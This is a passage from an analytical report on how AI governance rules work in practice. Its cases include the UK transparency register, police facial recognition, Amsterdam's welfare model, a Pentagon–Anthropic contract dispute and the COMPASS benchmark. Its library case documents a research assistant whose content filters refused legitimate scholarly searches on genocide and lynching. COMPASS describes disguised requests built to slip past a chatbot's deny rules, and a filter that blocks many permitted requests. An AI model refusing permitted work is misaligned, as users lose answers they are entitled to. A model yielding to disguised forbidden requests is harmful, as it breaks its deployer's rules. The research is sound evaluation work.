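The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a rare example in this field of a voluntary framework that later became a requirement. British public bodies have been able to publish records of their algorithmic tools under it since early 2022, and in February 2024 the government announced that publication would become mandatory for central departments.

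Few government bodies published algorithmic transparency records voluntarily. A National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023 found that about 32 of 87 government bodies (37%) had deployed AI. Yet the register held only about six records in spring 2024, according to figures in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a government blog post.

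The announcement didn't change much at first either. In November 2024, The Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since publication became mandatory. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that teams don't send in their records straight away just because ministers have agreed. Her team drew up a plan for working with departments. In December 2024, the government published *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy*, specifying which bodies and tools the duty covered.

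The register then grew quickly, to 59 records by May 2025. The government compiled a list of the tools that departments were using in March 2025 and committed to publishing a record for every tool in scope by the end of the year. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the government met that target, with 125 records in total. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus* lists 136 records from 73 public bodies, which may be a later or slightly different count.

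Some of the growth would probably have happened anyway as departments bought more AI, but a rise from six records to 59 in a year is hard to explain without the mandate and the team that chased departments. The list also made an important difference because officials could check the register against it to see which records were missing. However, it left out tools adopted after March 2025 and those of the many public bodies attached to departments.

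A register can also contain many records that tell readers very little. Australia has required most national agencies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are difficult to locate or uninformative. New York City's register of its own algorithms reached a record size in March 2026, but according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), state auditors pointed out that the city relies on its agencies to report their own tools.

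None of these registers directly requires an institution to change a tool, so a department that publishes an honest record of a poor system has met its duty. In terms of the four levels, Britain's mandate changed procedure and some staff conduct, but its effect on the systems is unknown.

### Police and facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and returns possible matches. Many American police departments have written policies that treat a match as a lead and require officers to find other evidence before making an arrest.

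In January 2025, The Washington Post reported that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people after a facial recognition match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this went against the department's own policy. The reporters found detailed enough records at only 23 departments, so the findings don't give a national rate. Many departments keep no such records or don't release them, and their officers could ignore the policy without anyone outside noticing.

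One of the people arrested was Christopher Gatlin, who spent more than a year in jail after software matched him to surveillance footage of an attack on a security guard near St. Louis. Police also had the guard pick him out from a set of photographs, although the guard had suffered a brain injury in the attack.

An identification like this isn't independent of the match, though it can look like the corroboration that a policy requires. The software searches for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness who sees the top result among five strangers may well choose that person even if they are innocent. An officer can therefore follow the wording of the policy and defeat its purpose, which is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described.

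Detroit adopted a more precise rule in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. The settlement forbids arrests based only on a match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. It also required the police to audit earlier cases. Supervisors enforce ordinary department policies, and they may want the same arrest as the officer who breaks one. A federal court can enforce the settlement against the department for four years.

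A law can fail in the same way as a policy if the police are the only ones reporting on compliance. A 2022 New Orleans ordinance limited facial recognition to searches for specific suspects in violent crimes and required the police to report its use to the city council. In May 2025, The Washington Post reported that officers had received live alerts for about two years from a private network of cameras that scanned passers-by for wanted people. The police had left the resulting arrests out of their reports to the council. The department's head had paused the alerts a few weeks before the story appeared, when reporters were already asking questions.

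Federal immigration officers also use facial recognition, through an app called Mobile Fortify. Homeland Security classifies the app as high-impact and says in its inventory that it has sufficient monitoring. But the department gives no accuracy figures, and ICE says it does not own, train, test or evaluate the underlying models, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Congress's auditors found the required information in the department's January inventory, but they did not assess whether the app identifies people correctly.

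### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Much of what Amsterdam did, by contrast, was voluntary. The city wanted software to help choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate for errors or fraud. The Dutch had reason to be careful after the national tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm that used nationality.

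The city spent years on the model, called Smart Check. Developers chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, gave it 15 characteristics of each applicant and left out nationality, age and gender. The city also hired Deloitte and consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which opposed the idea. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project and published their findings in June 2025.

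The first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, probably because other characteristics carried some of the same information. Developers reweighted the past cases used to train the model, which narrowed the gap considerably.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. It also recommended more investigations than human caseworkers, but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The city dropped the project later that year, after spending roughly €500,000.

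People disagree about whether this was a success. It can be considered one because the city looked for bias, found it, and gave up a system it had worked on for years. Hardly any other deployer described so far has done that. If Amsterdam had skipped the pilot, the model would have looked ready in the tests on past cases.

Critics reply that the city could have saved the money by listening to the benefit recipients, who objected to treating applicants as suspects. Bias tests could never have answered that objection, because even a successful pilot would have given the city a fairer way to do something the people affected didn't want it to do. This fits Green's criticism that tech ethics concentrates on the design of a product and neglects whether to have it.

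Smart Check is only one model, so it is weak evidence for the more pessimistic conclusion others draw, that developers can't engineer fairness into a system like this. It learned from only a few thousand past investigations, and machine learning models often perform differently in live use than in tests. Dropping it didn't make welfare decisions fair either, because caseworkers, who can also be biased, went back to choosing whom to investigate.

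Smart Check was still a successful test of a framework, because the city's process changed what happened to the system. Neither Local Law 144 nor Britain's register requires such a change.

### What went with compliance

In these cases, the details of each rule seem to matter more than whether it is a law, a policy or a voluntary commitment. Britain's register grew much faster after publication became mandatory, but a New York law with fines attached produced 18 audits from 391 employers.

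| Rule | Deadline | Public record | Outside checker | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | April 3, 2026 | Yes, but agencies write it themselves | Inspectors general, mostly afterwards | Agency should stop using the system |
| Local Law 144 | Yearly audit | Only if the employer thinks the law applies | City officials, mostly after complaints | Employer keeps using it |
| UK register | End of 2025 for tools already listed | Yes | A central team with a list of tools | Department keeps using it |
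| Police policies | None | Rarely | Usually none | Arrest goes ahead |
| Smart Check | End of the pilot | Partly | Consultants, benefit recipients and later journalists | City doesn't launch it |

Activity surged around deadlines, but most of the work finished on time was documentation. Veterans Affairs completed its entries around April 3, and British departments published records for the tools on the government's list by the end of 2025.

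Public records worked best where somebody knew what was missing from them. British officials had a list to check the records against. In New York, nobody outside a company knew whether it used hiring software, so a missing audit went unnoticed.

Outside checkers found problems that institutions had missed or left unreported, such as the 16 extra apparent violations in New York and the untraceable tests at the IRS. But they usually arrived late, and most could only recommend changes. ICML's organisers checked the reviews themselves and could reject papers immediately.

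Rules that require stopping by default have the most direct effect on systems, but they seem to work better before launch than after. Amsterdam only had to keep its old process. A federal agency that switches off a working tool disrupts the staff who rely on it, so managers have a strong reason to relabel the tool instead.

The relabelling suggests a fifth feature, who decides whether the rule applies, which may matter as much as the other four. Federal agencies judge for themselves whether their AI is high-impact, and New York employers judge whether their software "substantially assists" a decision. Both have an obvious interest in answering no. The inspector general who disagreed about the Palantir pilot could challenge the agency's answer but couldn't overrule it.

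Five cases are too few to establish which feature matters most, especially since journalists and auditors tend to investigate where they expect trouble. But the weakness in who decides whether a system qualifies as high-impact would be fairly easy to fix. OMB already asks agencies to publish a summary of their reasons when they decide that a system in a presumed high-impact category doesn't qualify. It could refuse to recognise the decision until the summary is published. Under that rule, Customs and Border Protection would have had to keep its safeguards for the travellers' identity tool until it explained why they were no longer necessary.

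## When has a buyer changed a vendor's model?

OMB can tell federal agencies to stop using an AI system, but its memo M-25-21 doesn't require the vendor to improve it. An institution that wants a different product has to get the vendor to change it, whether by complaining, writing terms into a contract or threatening to leave. Few public cases show this working. Librarians got one vendor to loosen a content filter, and US national security agencies got their own versions of a model. Other buyers took the product as it was, asked for information about it, or went elsewhere.

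### The library searches that returned nothing

Clarivate sells two library search systems, Primo and Summon. It released a research assistant for Primo in September 2024 and one for Summon in March 2025. Within a week of the Summon release, librarians on a mailing list for Summon users reported that searches for "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre" produced an error message. Both phrases refer to the 1921 events in Tulsa, Oklahoma, when a white mob attacked the city's Black residents and burned down much of their neighbourhood.

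Jay Singley, who runs the circulation desk at a North Carolina school's library, then tested other subjects systematically and published the results on July 21, 2025. *We Couldn’t Generate an Answer for your Question* lists 13 more searches that failed that spring, including "Armenian genocide", "History of genocides", "lynching in the united states" and "covid data".

Ex Libris told librarians that the cause was its AI provider's safeguards. "It's not something the Primo or Summon applications control," it wrote, suggesting other wording, such as "tulsa black wall street". Librarians asked who the provider was, what its policies were, which subjects it blocked and whether libraries could control the filter themselves. They still had no full answer when Singley's post appeared four months later.

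Readers could still find the books and articles with an ordinary catalogue search. Singley worried that students who saw the error would take it as a judgment on their topic, choose another and never mention the error to a librarian.

Some of the searches may have failed because they were too short. According to Ex Libris, a question to the Primo assistant must have at least two words and ten characters, and anything shorter gets the same error message. Five of Singley's 13 searches fall short of that: "covid", "COVID-19", "lynching", "january 6" and "Gaza war". If Summon had the same rule in spring 2025, these would have failed without any filter. The rule can't explain every failure, because the other eight searches and both Tulsa searches were long enough. But the message gave no reason, so librarians couldn't tell whether a subject was blocked or a question was too short.

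### Where the filter sat

A week after Singley's post, the librarian Aaron Tay published *The AI powered Library Search That Refused to Search* in his newsletter, *Aaron Tay's Musings about librarianship*. He disclosed that he was a member of Clarivate's Academia AI Advisory Council but was writing in a personal capacity. He had first blamed the language model's safety training. *Guardrails don't fit with scholarship*, a librarian's blog post that quotes him, reports that he then concluded the errors came from Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft cloud service that supplied the model. Tay thought the model developer's safeguards were probably milder, because people dislike a model that refuses too much, whereas Microsoft was protecting cautious corporate customers.

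Clarivate later published its own account, which describes safeguards at three levels.

| Level | Who controls it | What it does | How it can block honest research |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and related guardrails | Clarivate | Tells the model to rely on scholarly sources and turn away questions such as which electric car to buy | Defences against hidden instructions may reject a legitimate question that looks suspicious |
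| The model's safety layer | The model developer | Checks the question and the draft answer for harmful or illegal uses | May suppress topics in history, politics, medicine and social science |
| The cloud provider's content filter | Microsoft, which lets customers adjust it | Blocks text that breaks the provider's rules on acceptable use | May block questions about war crimes or atrocities |

Microsoft's filter sorts text into categories such as violence and hate and rates its severity. By default, it blocks text rated medium or above. A classifier like this reacts to what the text contains and has little information about why someone wrote it, so a historian's question about lynching can resemble a threat.

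The research assistant uses the language model twice, first for the keyword search and then for the overview of five abstracts. If the filter checks the input and output each time, a single question has to pass four checks. A harmless question could pass the first check and still fail the third because one of the abstracts describes a massacre. This would explain two failures shown in the University of Aberdeen's *AI-Powered Searching with Primo Research Assistant*, one where the assistant returns nothing and one where it lists five sources without an overview.

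Clarivate's account also casts doubt on the first reply librarians received. Clarivate refers to "the content filter settings we used" and says it had since adjusted them. It may be literally true that the Primo and Summon applications didn't control the filter, but Clarivate, which owned them, controlled it within Microsoft's limits. Librarians who believed the reply could have given up or spent months lobbying Microsoft.

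### Why did Clarivate change the settings?

IIT Library reported on September 8, 2025 that adjusting the filter had fixed the problem. That was about six months after the first complaints and seven weeks after Singley's post. According to Clarivate, searches on genocide and civil rights history now returned results, while requests for weapon-building instructions stayed blocked.

Winona State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Research* gives an outside check from September 24. "Genocide in Palestine", one of the searches on Singley's list, now produced a summary. "COVID-19" and "Gaza War" still failed, but "How many people have died of COVID 19?" and "War in Gaza" worked. Both failed searches are eight characters long, so the length rule probably explains the failures better than a filter that blocks "Gaza War" but allows "War in Gaza".

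Librarians' commitment to intellectual freedom helps explain why anybody found the problem. A profession that cared less about controversial subjects might never have searched for them, or might have accepted the errors as a sensible precaution. By October 2025, the assistants were live at more than 600 institutions and handled more than 90,000 searches a week (Kuchar and Bloch-Winkler, 2025, *Empower your Research and Discovery with Primo and Summon Research Assistant*), an average of about 150 per institution. If the filter had blocked one search in 300, an average library would have had one failure every two weeks, and its librarians would rarely have been watching when it happened. The mailing list let librarians connect isolated failures.

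But commitment and private complaints had achieved little by July. Singley's post doesn't cite any library's AI policy either. The ALA approved its AI guidance only in June 2026, too late to have caused the change, though an older professional norm may have caused it.

The timing suggests that publicity mattered. Four months of messages on a mailing list had led to advice to rephrase the question, but seven weeks after Singley's public post, the searches worked. Tay's post also reached a large audience for its subject. He ranked it among his newsletter's most-read posts in a later retrospective, *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, though he was still unsure how serious the problem was.

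Clarivate gives a different account, saying that the original settings suited the tools at their 2024 launch but that it found the filters over-sensitive as more people used them. It also says it tests such changes carefully and introduces them gradually, so work on this one could have begun before July. Clarivate doesn't give the date of its decision, which would be the most useful evidence.

The effect of customer pressure is hard to separate from that of publicity, because the people reading about the problem were Clarivate's customers. They could also see that other products didn't have it. In *Guardrails don't fit with scholarship*, a librarian describes trying a database from EBSCO, a competitor, and Scite, an AI research tool. Neither refused, nor did Clarivate's own ProQuest One Business. The librarian concluded that Clarivate should insist on a change or use another supplier. Customers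 also had a formal channel through Clarivate's advisory council. Clarivate says the council's early meetings covered bias and transparency in AI search. The company put content filtering on the council's agenda and announced a working group on the subject.

Publicity probably determined when Clarivate acted, and it worked because Clarivate depends on libraries as customers. A newspaper story about a filter that didn't bother paying customers might have had less effect.

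A fourth possibility is that Microsoft loosened the filter itself, which would explain part of the change. In *updates to content filtering*, a post on Microsoft's support site, an Azure customer reported that the filter had blocked a prompt containing a workplace incident report about 60% of the time as possible self-harm. Some weeks later the prompt passed, although the customer had changed neither it nor the settings. Another customer reported in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026) that text the filter had blocked as high severity was now rated low and allowed through. These two customer complaints don't show that the filter loosened for Clarivate in summer 2025, but they suggest that a library shouldn't assume a search that works today will work next term.

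### Taking the product as sold

Librarians had also asked for local control of the filter, but Ex Libris still lists no setting for it. Clarivate chooses the level of filtering for every library, though a school might want more and a university department of genocide studies might want almost none.

The University of Aberdeen accepts the filter and explains it to readers. Its guide says the guardrails "filter out topics considered by the company to be controversial or sensitive". If the assistant returns nothing, the guide advises readers to start again with a new, clear question. If it lists sources but gives no overview, they can also follow a link to Primo's ordinary search. The guide doesn't say whether Aberdeen ever objected to the filter. This explanation is more honest than an unexplained error message would be, and the link gives readers another way to search. But the university has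 to explain a decision made by companies further up the supply chain, and readers have to reword their questions.

The Scholarly Kitchen (2025) argued that libraries had begun to give up this kind of control before AI, in what it called "a fundamental transfer of intellectual control". Local cataloguers once chose their own subject headings, but modern discovery systems load millions of vendor records into a library's search page with little local oversight.

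Publishers, unlike libraries, can apparently keep a whole collection out of the Primo assistant. It excludes everything from Elsevier and JSTOR, even when the material reaches Clarivate through another company. Ex Libris says it will keep the list of exclusions up to date because some content providers are discussing generative AI with their stakeholders, which implies that the providers decide what is excluded. A publisher owns content that Clarivate needs for the assistant and can't easily replace. A single library's leverage is mainly the threat of cancelling its subscription. A hypothetical subscription of $250,000 a year would be about 0.01% of Clarivate's annual revenue of roughly $2.5 billion.

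A buyer can also stop using a product without getting the vendor to improve it. The universities that switched off Turnitin's AI detector protected their own students from it, but the detector stayed the same for everyone else.

### Buying together

Small buyers can gain leverage by buying together. If a vendor earns $50 million a year from 500 cities that each pay $100,000, one city that refuses to sign puts 0.2% of the vendor's revenue at risk, while 100 cities refusing together put 20% at risk.

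The GovAI Coalition, which San José began in late 2023, is a partial example. It grew to include hundreds of public agencies and publishes two documents for vendors. Vendors use the fact sheet to describe a system's purpose, the data used to train and test it, its measured performance, its known biases and the conditions in which it works badly. The vendor agreement is a set of standard contract terms. The two are meant to be used together, because only a contract makes the vendor responsible for its answers on the fact sheet.

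A small town can use terms it could never have afforded to draft. Vendors save work too, so they have a reason to cooperate other than fear of losing a sale.

Some vendors do supply the information. San José's public register of algorithms describes commercial products the city uses, including a translation tool from Google, live interpretation software from Wordly and a system from LYT that gives buses priority at traffic lights. The register shows that a city can get usable answers from Google and from much smaller companies, but not that any of them changed a product in response.

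There is no well-known case of a vendor redesigning a system because of the coalition's terms, and no public count of the vendors that signed or refused them. Negotiations over city contracts rarely make news, so changes may have gone unnoticed. A vendor that expects questions about bias might also test for it in advance, which outsiders would rarely see.

The coalition's main weakness is that members share documents without promising to act together. A vendor can refuse a clause in San José and still win the contract in the next city. The 20% in the example would count only if the cities agreed not to buy without the clause, and kept to that agreement even when one of them urgently needed the product.

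### The US government and "unbiased" models

Unlike the cities, the federal government has one office that can set buying terms for most of its agencies. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". Under the order, models must put accuracy first, acknowledge uncertainty, and not favour a political view in their answers unless the user asks for one. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures.

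Under the memorandum, agencies must make compliance with the principles a condition of contracts for language models. They must also obtain basic documents from the vendor, including its acceptable use policy, information about the model and guidance for users, along with a way to report bad answers. An agency can ask for more, such as details of the system prompt or content filters. The order also makes the vendor liable for the cost of removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke its terms and failed to fix the breach.

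The administration argued that agencies can't rely on a model that distorts facts to serve a political aim. Its order cited an AI product that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the American founders. Critics replied that there is no agreed test for neutrality, so the rule lets officials press companies to make models that suit the government of the day. Both concerns are reasonable. A benefits agency needs a model that gets facts right, but "truth-seeking" is as open to interpretation as "fairness" is in a hospital's principles, and in this case the government buyer interprets the term and can cancel the contract.

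It is hard to tell whether the terms have changed any model. The order's example came from a feature of Google's Gemini that Google had suspended in February 2024, within days of public ridicule and more than a year before the order. In February 2025, shortly after the change of administration and five months before the order, OpenAI revised its rules for its models to give more weight to intellectual freedom. OpenAI may have been anticipating what the new government would want, responding to users who disliked refusals, or both. Companies can comply with M-26-04 largely by supplying documents, and no agency is known to have cancelled a contract under it.

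The documents may be the more useful part for an ordinary deployer. A library has little chance of making a model developer explain its content filters, but if the developer has already written an explanation for a federal agency, the library can at least ask for a copy.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

National security agencies have come closest to getting a different model. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers, which it said it built using their feedback. Among other differences, these models refused less often when working with classified material. The request was commercially attractive, technically feasible and within what Anthropic was willing to allow.

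The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, later asked for something Anthropic would not allow. The department had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 the two signed a $200 million contract, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The dispute began that autumn, when the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and objected to a clause in Anthropic's terms of use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026).

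Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security work, but it still prohibited customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes most of what followed, drawing on the appeals court's opinion.

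| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" wording in AI contracts |
| February 26 | Anthropic refused, a day before Hegseth's deadline |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk |
| March 6 | The department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| March 26 | A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic at an early stage |
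| April 8 | The federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the declaration in the meantime |
| August 27 | The California judge set aside a designation made under one law |
| September 25 | The appeals court upheld the designation made under another, by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

A supply chain risk designation normally protects the government from products that an enemy could sabotage. Here, the government went beyond ending its own contract with Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

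#### The government's case

The government argued that the armed forces can't depend on a supplier that decides which lawful missions its product may serve. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needed full access to any model in its sensitive systems and that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful uses.

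Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this had raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Media reports in the court record said that the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

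#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that it had stated its restrictions openly in a contract, the opposite of sabotage, and that it had no back door or remote switch for turning Claude off. It also argued that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety. The California judge, Rita Lin, agreed about the designation before her and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

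The appeals court was considering a broader law, passed in 2018, and disagreed about the motive. In its view, the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of its opinions on regulation. The majority wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and read the law to cover any supplier that can "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function.

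Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The court's answer about the remote switch therefore applies to any deployer that relies on updates, including those outside the military.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, not at a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports.

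Henderson's warning matters for judging this episode as a case of buyer's power. Refusing to renew a contract is ordinary bargaining, but a customer that can also forbid other companies to deal with the vendor has a power that no library or hospital has. The precedent could make vendors drop safety restrictions they would otherwise have kept. The government's worry about relying on a supplier that sets its own conditions is legitimate, but the department could have addressed it by buying from another supplier.

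#### Where it stands

Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the case was still open in November 2026. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full appeals court to take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. Until then, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

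The department has meanwhile changed suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September 10, roughly a week after the original 180 days ran out. Michael said that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. He also said it had been a mistake to depend on a single model, whoever made it.

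The world's best-funded military needed about six months to replace most of its use of one supplier's model, even with several competitors eager to take over. A hospital whose AI is built into its record system would probably find switching harder.

The $200 million contract gave the department less leverage than its size suggests. That figure was a ceiling over two years, so the contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion annual rate at which Anthropic put its revenue in February 2026. The larger threat was probably to Anthropic's business with defense contractors. In April, the appeals court described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk" of financial loss, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

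### What separated the successes from the failures

| Case | What the buyer wanted | Share of the vendor's revenue | Who held the setting | Time to change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries and Clarivate | Answers on subjects such as genocide | Tiny for each library; large for all libraries together | Clarivate, within Microsoft's limits | About six months, or seven weeks from the first public post | Most of the retested searches worked; no local control |
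| Aberdeen and Clarivate | No public request for a change | Probably tiny | Clarivate, within Microsoft's limits | Not applicable | The guide tells readers how to work around the filter |
| GovAI Coalition | Information and standard contract terms | Small for each city | The vendors | Unknown | Some vendors supply information; no known redesign |
| M-26-04 | "Truth-seeking" and "neutral" models | Unknown | Mostly the model developers | Unknown | New contract terms; effect on models unclear |
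| Defense Department and Anthropic | Permission for all lawful uses | About 0.7% at most | Anthropic | No change | The department moved to other suppliers |

The buyer's size doesn't predict the result well. Librarians with little money at stake got most of what they wanted, while the Defense Department, which threatened far more than one contract, did not. How much the vendor would have to give up seems to matter more. Clarivate already had access to the setting, its other customers were likely to welcome the change, and nobody at the company had a principled reason to keep blocking searches about lynching. The Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop two commitments that Anthropic had defended publicly.

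It probably also helped that libraries wanted fewer refusals, which a vendor can often provide by moving a threshold. A hospital that wanted its sepsis alarm to miss fewer patients without sounding more often would need a better model, because changing a setting can't achieve both. Claude Gov is the only case here in which a developer is known to have built different models for a customer, and that customer was the US national security establishment.

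These cases became public because somebody complained loudly, published a document or went to court. There is no public record when a vendor fixes a problem after one phone call or ignores the call, so buyers may succeed more or less often than these five cases suggest. If the librarians on the Summon mailing list had stopped after Ex Libris's first reply, their failed attempt would have gone uncounted.

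## Can a model be made to follow an institution's own rules?

An institution that can't get a vendor to change a product may still be able to write instructions for the model. Many hospitals that call their generative AI "self-developed" have probably done this with a commercial model, and a library that built its own chatbot would write the whole system prompt. Whoever writes the instructions has to turn a framework meant for people into text that changes the model's answers.

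### From a principle to a test

In *Compass*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for the chatbots of several invented organisations, including a healthcare company called MediCarePlus. One of MediCarePlus's rules forbids activities that need a clinical licence. Suppose the company had derived this rule from the principle of avoiding harm, which most AI frameworks contain.

| Step | Wording | What is lost |
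|---|---|---|
| Principle | AI should not harm patients | |
| Rule | The chatbot must not do work that needs a clinical licence, such as diagnosing from symptoms or adjusting doses | Other kinds of harm |
| Instruction | Never recommend a change of dose | The reason for the rule |
| Test | A patient asks whether to raise a blood pressure medicine from 10 mg to 20 mg, and the chatbot should refuse | Other ways of asking, and whether the refusal helped |

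The rule covers harm from bad medical advice. But the chatbot can also harm a patient by giving no useful answer, or by answering in a language the patient reads poorly.

The instruction leaves out the reason for the rule, which is that changing a dose takes a clinician's judgement about a particular patient. MediCarePlus allows its chatbot to give general information about approved treatments, which could include the usual dose of a medicine. A receptionist who knew the reason could distinguish stating the usual dose from advising a patient to take more, but a model given only the instruction might refuse to do either.

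The test uses one question to represent many possible conversations, and someone has to decide what counts as a pass. GPT-5 said it couldn't give medical advice, then explained that the higher dose could lower blood pressure further. A grader who looked only for a refusal would have passed this answer. The same grader would also pass a bare "I can't help with that", although it doesn't tell the patient to call a doctor.

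Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, examined this kind of translation on a larger scale, using language models to extract 1,003 obligations from 11 documents, including laws, financial regulations and the rules that AI developers publish for their own models. An expert checked 56 of the extracted rules and considered 95% of them faithful, but the extraction tended to drop qualifiers, which can make models look less compliant than they are. Similarly, if the ALA's advice that readers should be able to opt out "when possible" lost those two words, a library with a good reason for an exception would fail the test.

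### Permitted and forbidden requests

Choi and colleagues built COMPASS to measure whether a chatbot follows its organisation's rules. The test uses eight invented organisations, each with an allowlist of what its chatbot may do and a denylist of what it must refuse. A carmaker's chatbot, for example, may discuss crash-test ratings but must not mention other manufacturers. The other organisations include a city government, a financial company and a tutoring service.

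The researchers put the rules into the system prompt and used language models to write and screen 5,920 requests. Some forbidden requests were adversarial, meaning their wording disguised what the user wanted, and some permitted requests were deliberately written to look forbidden. Another model, GPT-5 mini, graded the answers.

| Type of request | Number of requests | Handled correctly, lowest to highest of seven models |
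|---|---|---|
| Permitted, plain | 384 | 97.5% to 99.8% |
| Permitted, but looks forbidden | 2,177 | 79.7% to 96.6% |
| Forbidden, plain | 516 | 13.0% to 39.6% |
| Forbidden, adversarial | 2,843 | 3.3% to 20.5% |

The abstract by Choi and colleagues reports that models refused 13% to 40% of adversarial requests. Their detailed results show that range for plain forbidden requests, and 3% to 20% for adversarial ones. The difference matters to a hospital because most patients don't disguise their questions.

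The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Gemma did best on plain forbidden requests and GPT-5 did worst. At MediCarePlus, GPT-5 correctly refused one of 60 plain forbidden requests. However, the researchers had set GPT-5 to do minimal reasoning before it answered, because they thought businesses would use it this way.

#### Failing to refuse is not always breaking a rule

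COMPASS passes a chatbot's response to a forbidden request only if the chatbot refuses, which is a stricter standard than not breaking the rule. If a user asks how the carmaker's car compares with a rival's, the chatbot could describe only the carmaker's car. COMPASS would probably fail that answer, even though the carmaker's system prompt tells the chatbot to "politely redirect" such questions.

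In the researchers' breakdown across the models, 63% of plain forbidden requests were not refused but got an answer the grader judged to be within the rules. Only about 11% got an answer that broke a rule, compared with about 25% of adversarial requests.

These lower figures could be underestimates. The grader's instructions included the rules and the chatbot's answer but not the user's question, so a reply such as "Yes, that should be fine" might look harmless when the question was about doubling a dose. The researchers also sorted the failed answers to adversarial requests by type of violation. In commercial models, more than 60% were refusals followed by the forbidden content, as in GPT-5's answer about blood pressure medicine. That is hard to reconcile with a breakdown of the failures in which most broke no rule.

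The best check on the grader is also fairly small. One expert graded the answers for the city government and agreed with the grader's overall verdict 95% of the time.

### What the remedies cost

Choi and colleagues tried three quick remedies on five of the models. They told the chatbot more firmly to refuse, gave it eight examples of requests with suitable answers, or placed a filter in front of it. The filter was a small, cheap model that was given the organisation's rules and blocked any request it classified as forbidden. The table shows the percentage of requests that Claude Sonnet 4 handled correctly.

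| Remedy | Permitted, plain | Permitted, looks forbidden | Forbidden, plain | Forbidden, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 92.8 | 22.1 | 20.5 |
| Firmer instruction | 99.0 | 92.3 | 23.1 | 19.8 |
| Eight examples | 98.1 | 87.2 | 28.0 | 33.9 |
| Filter | 93.3 | 36.9 | 96.5 | 60.6 |

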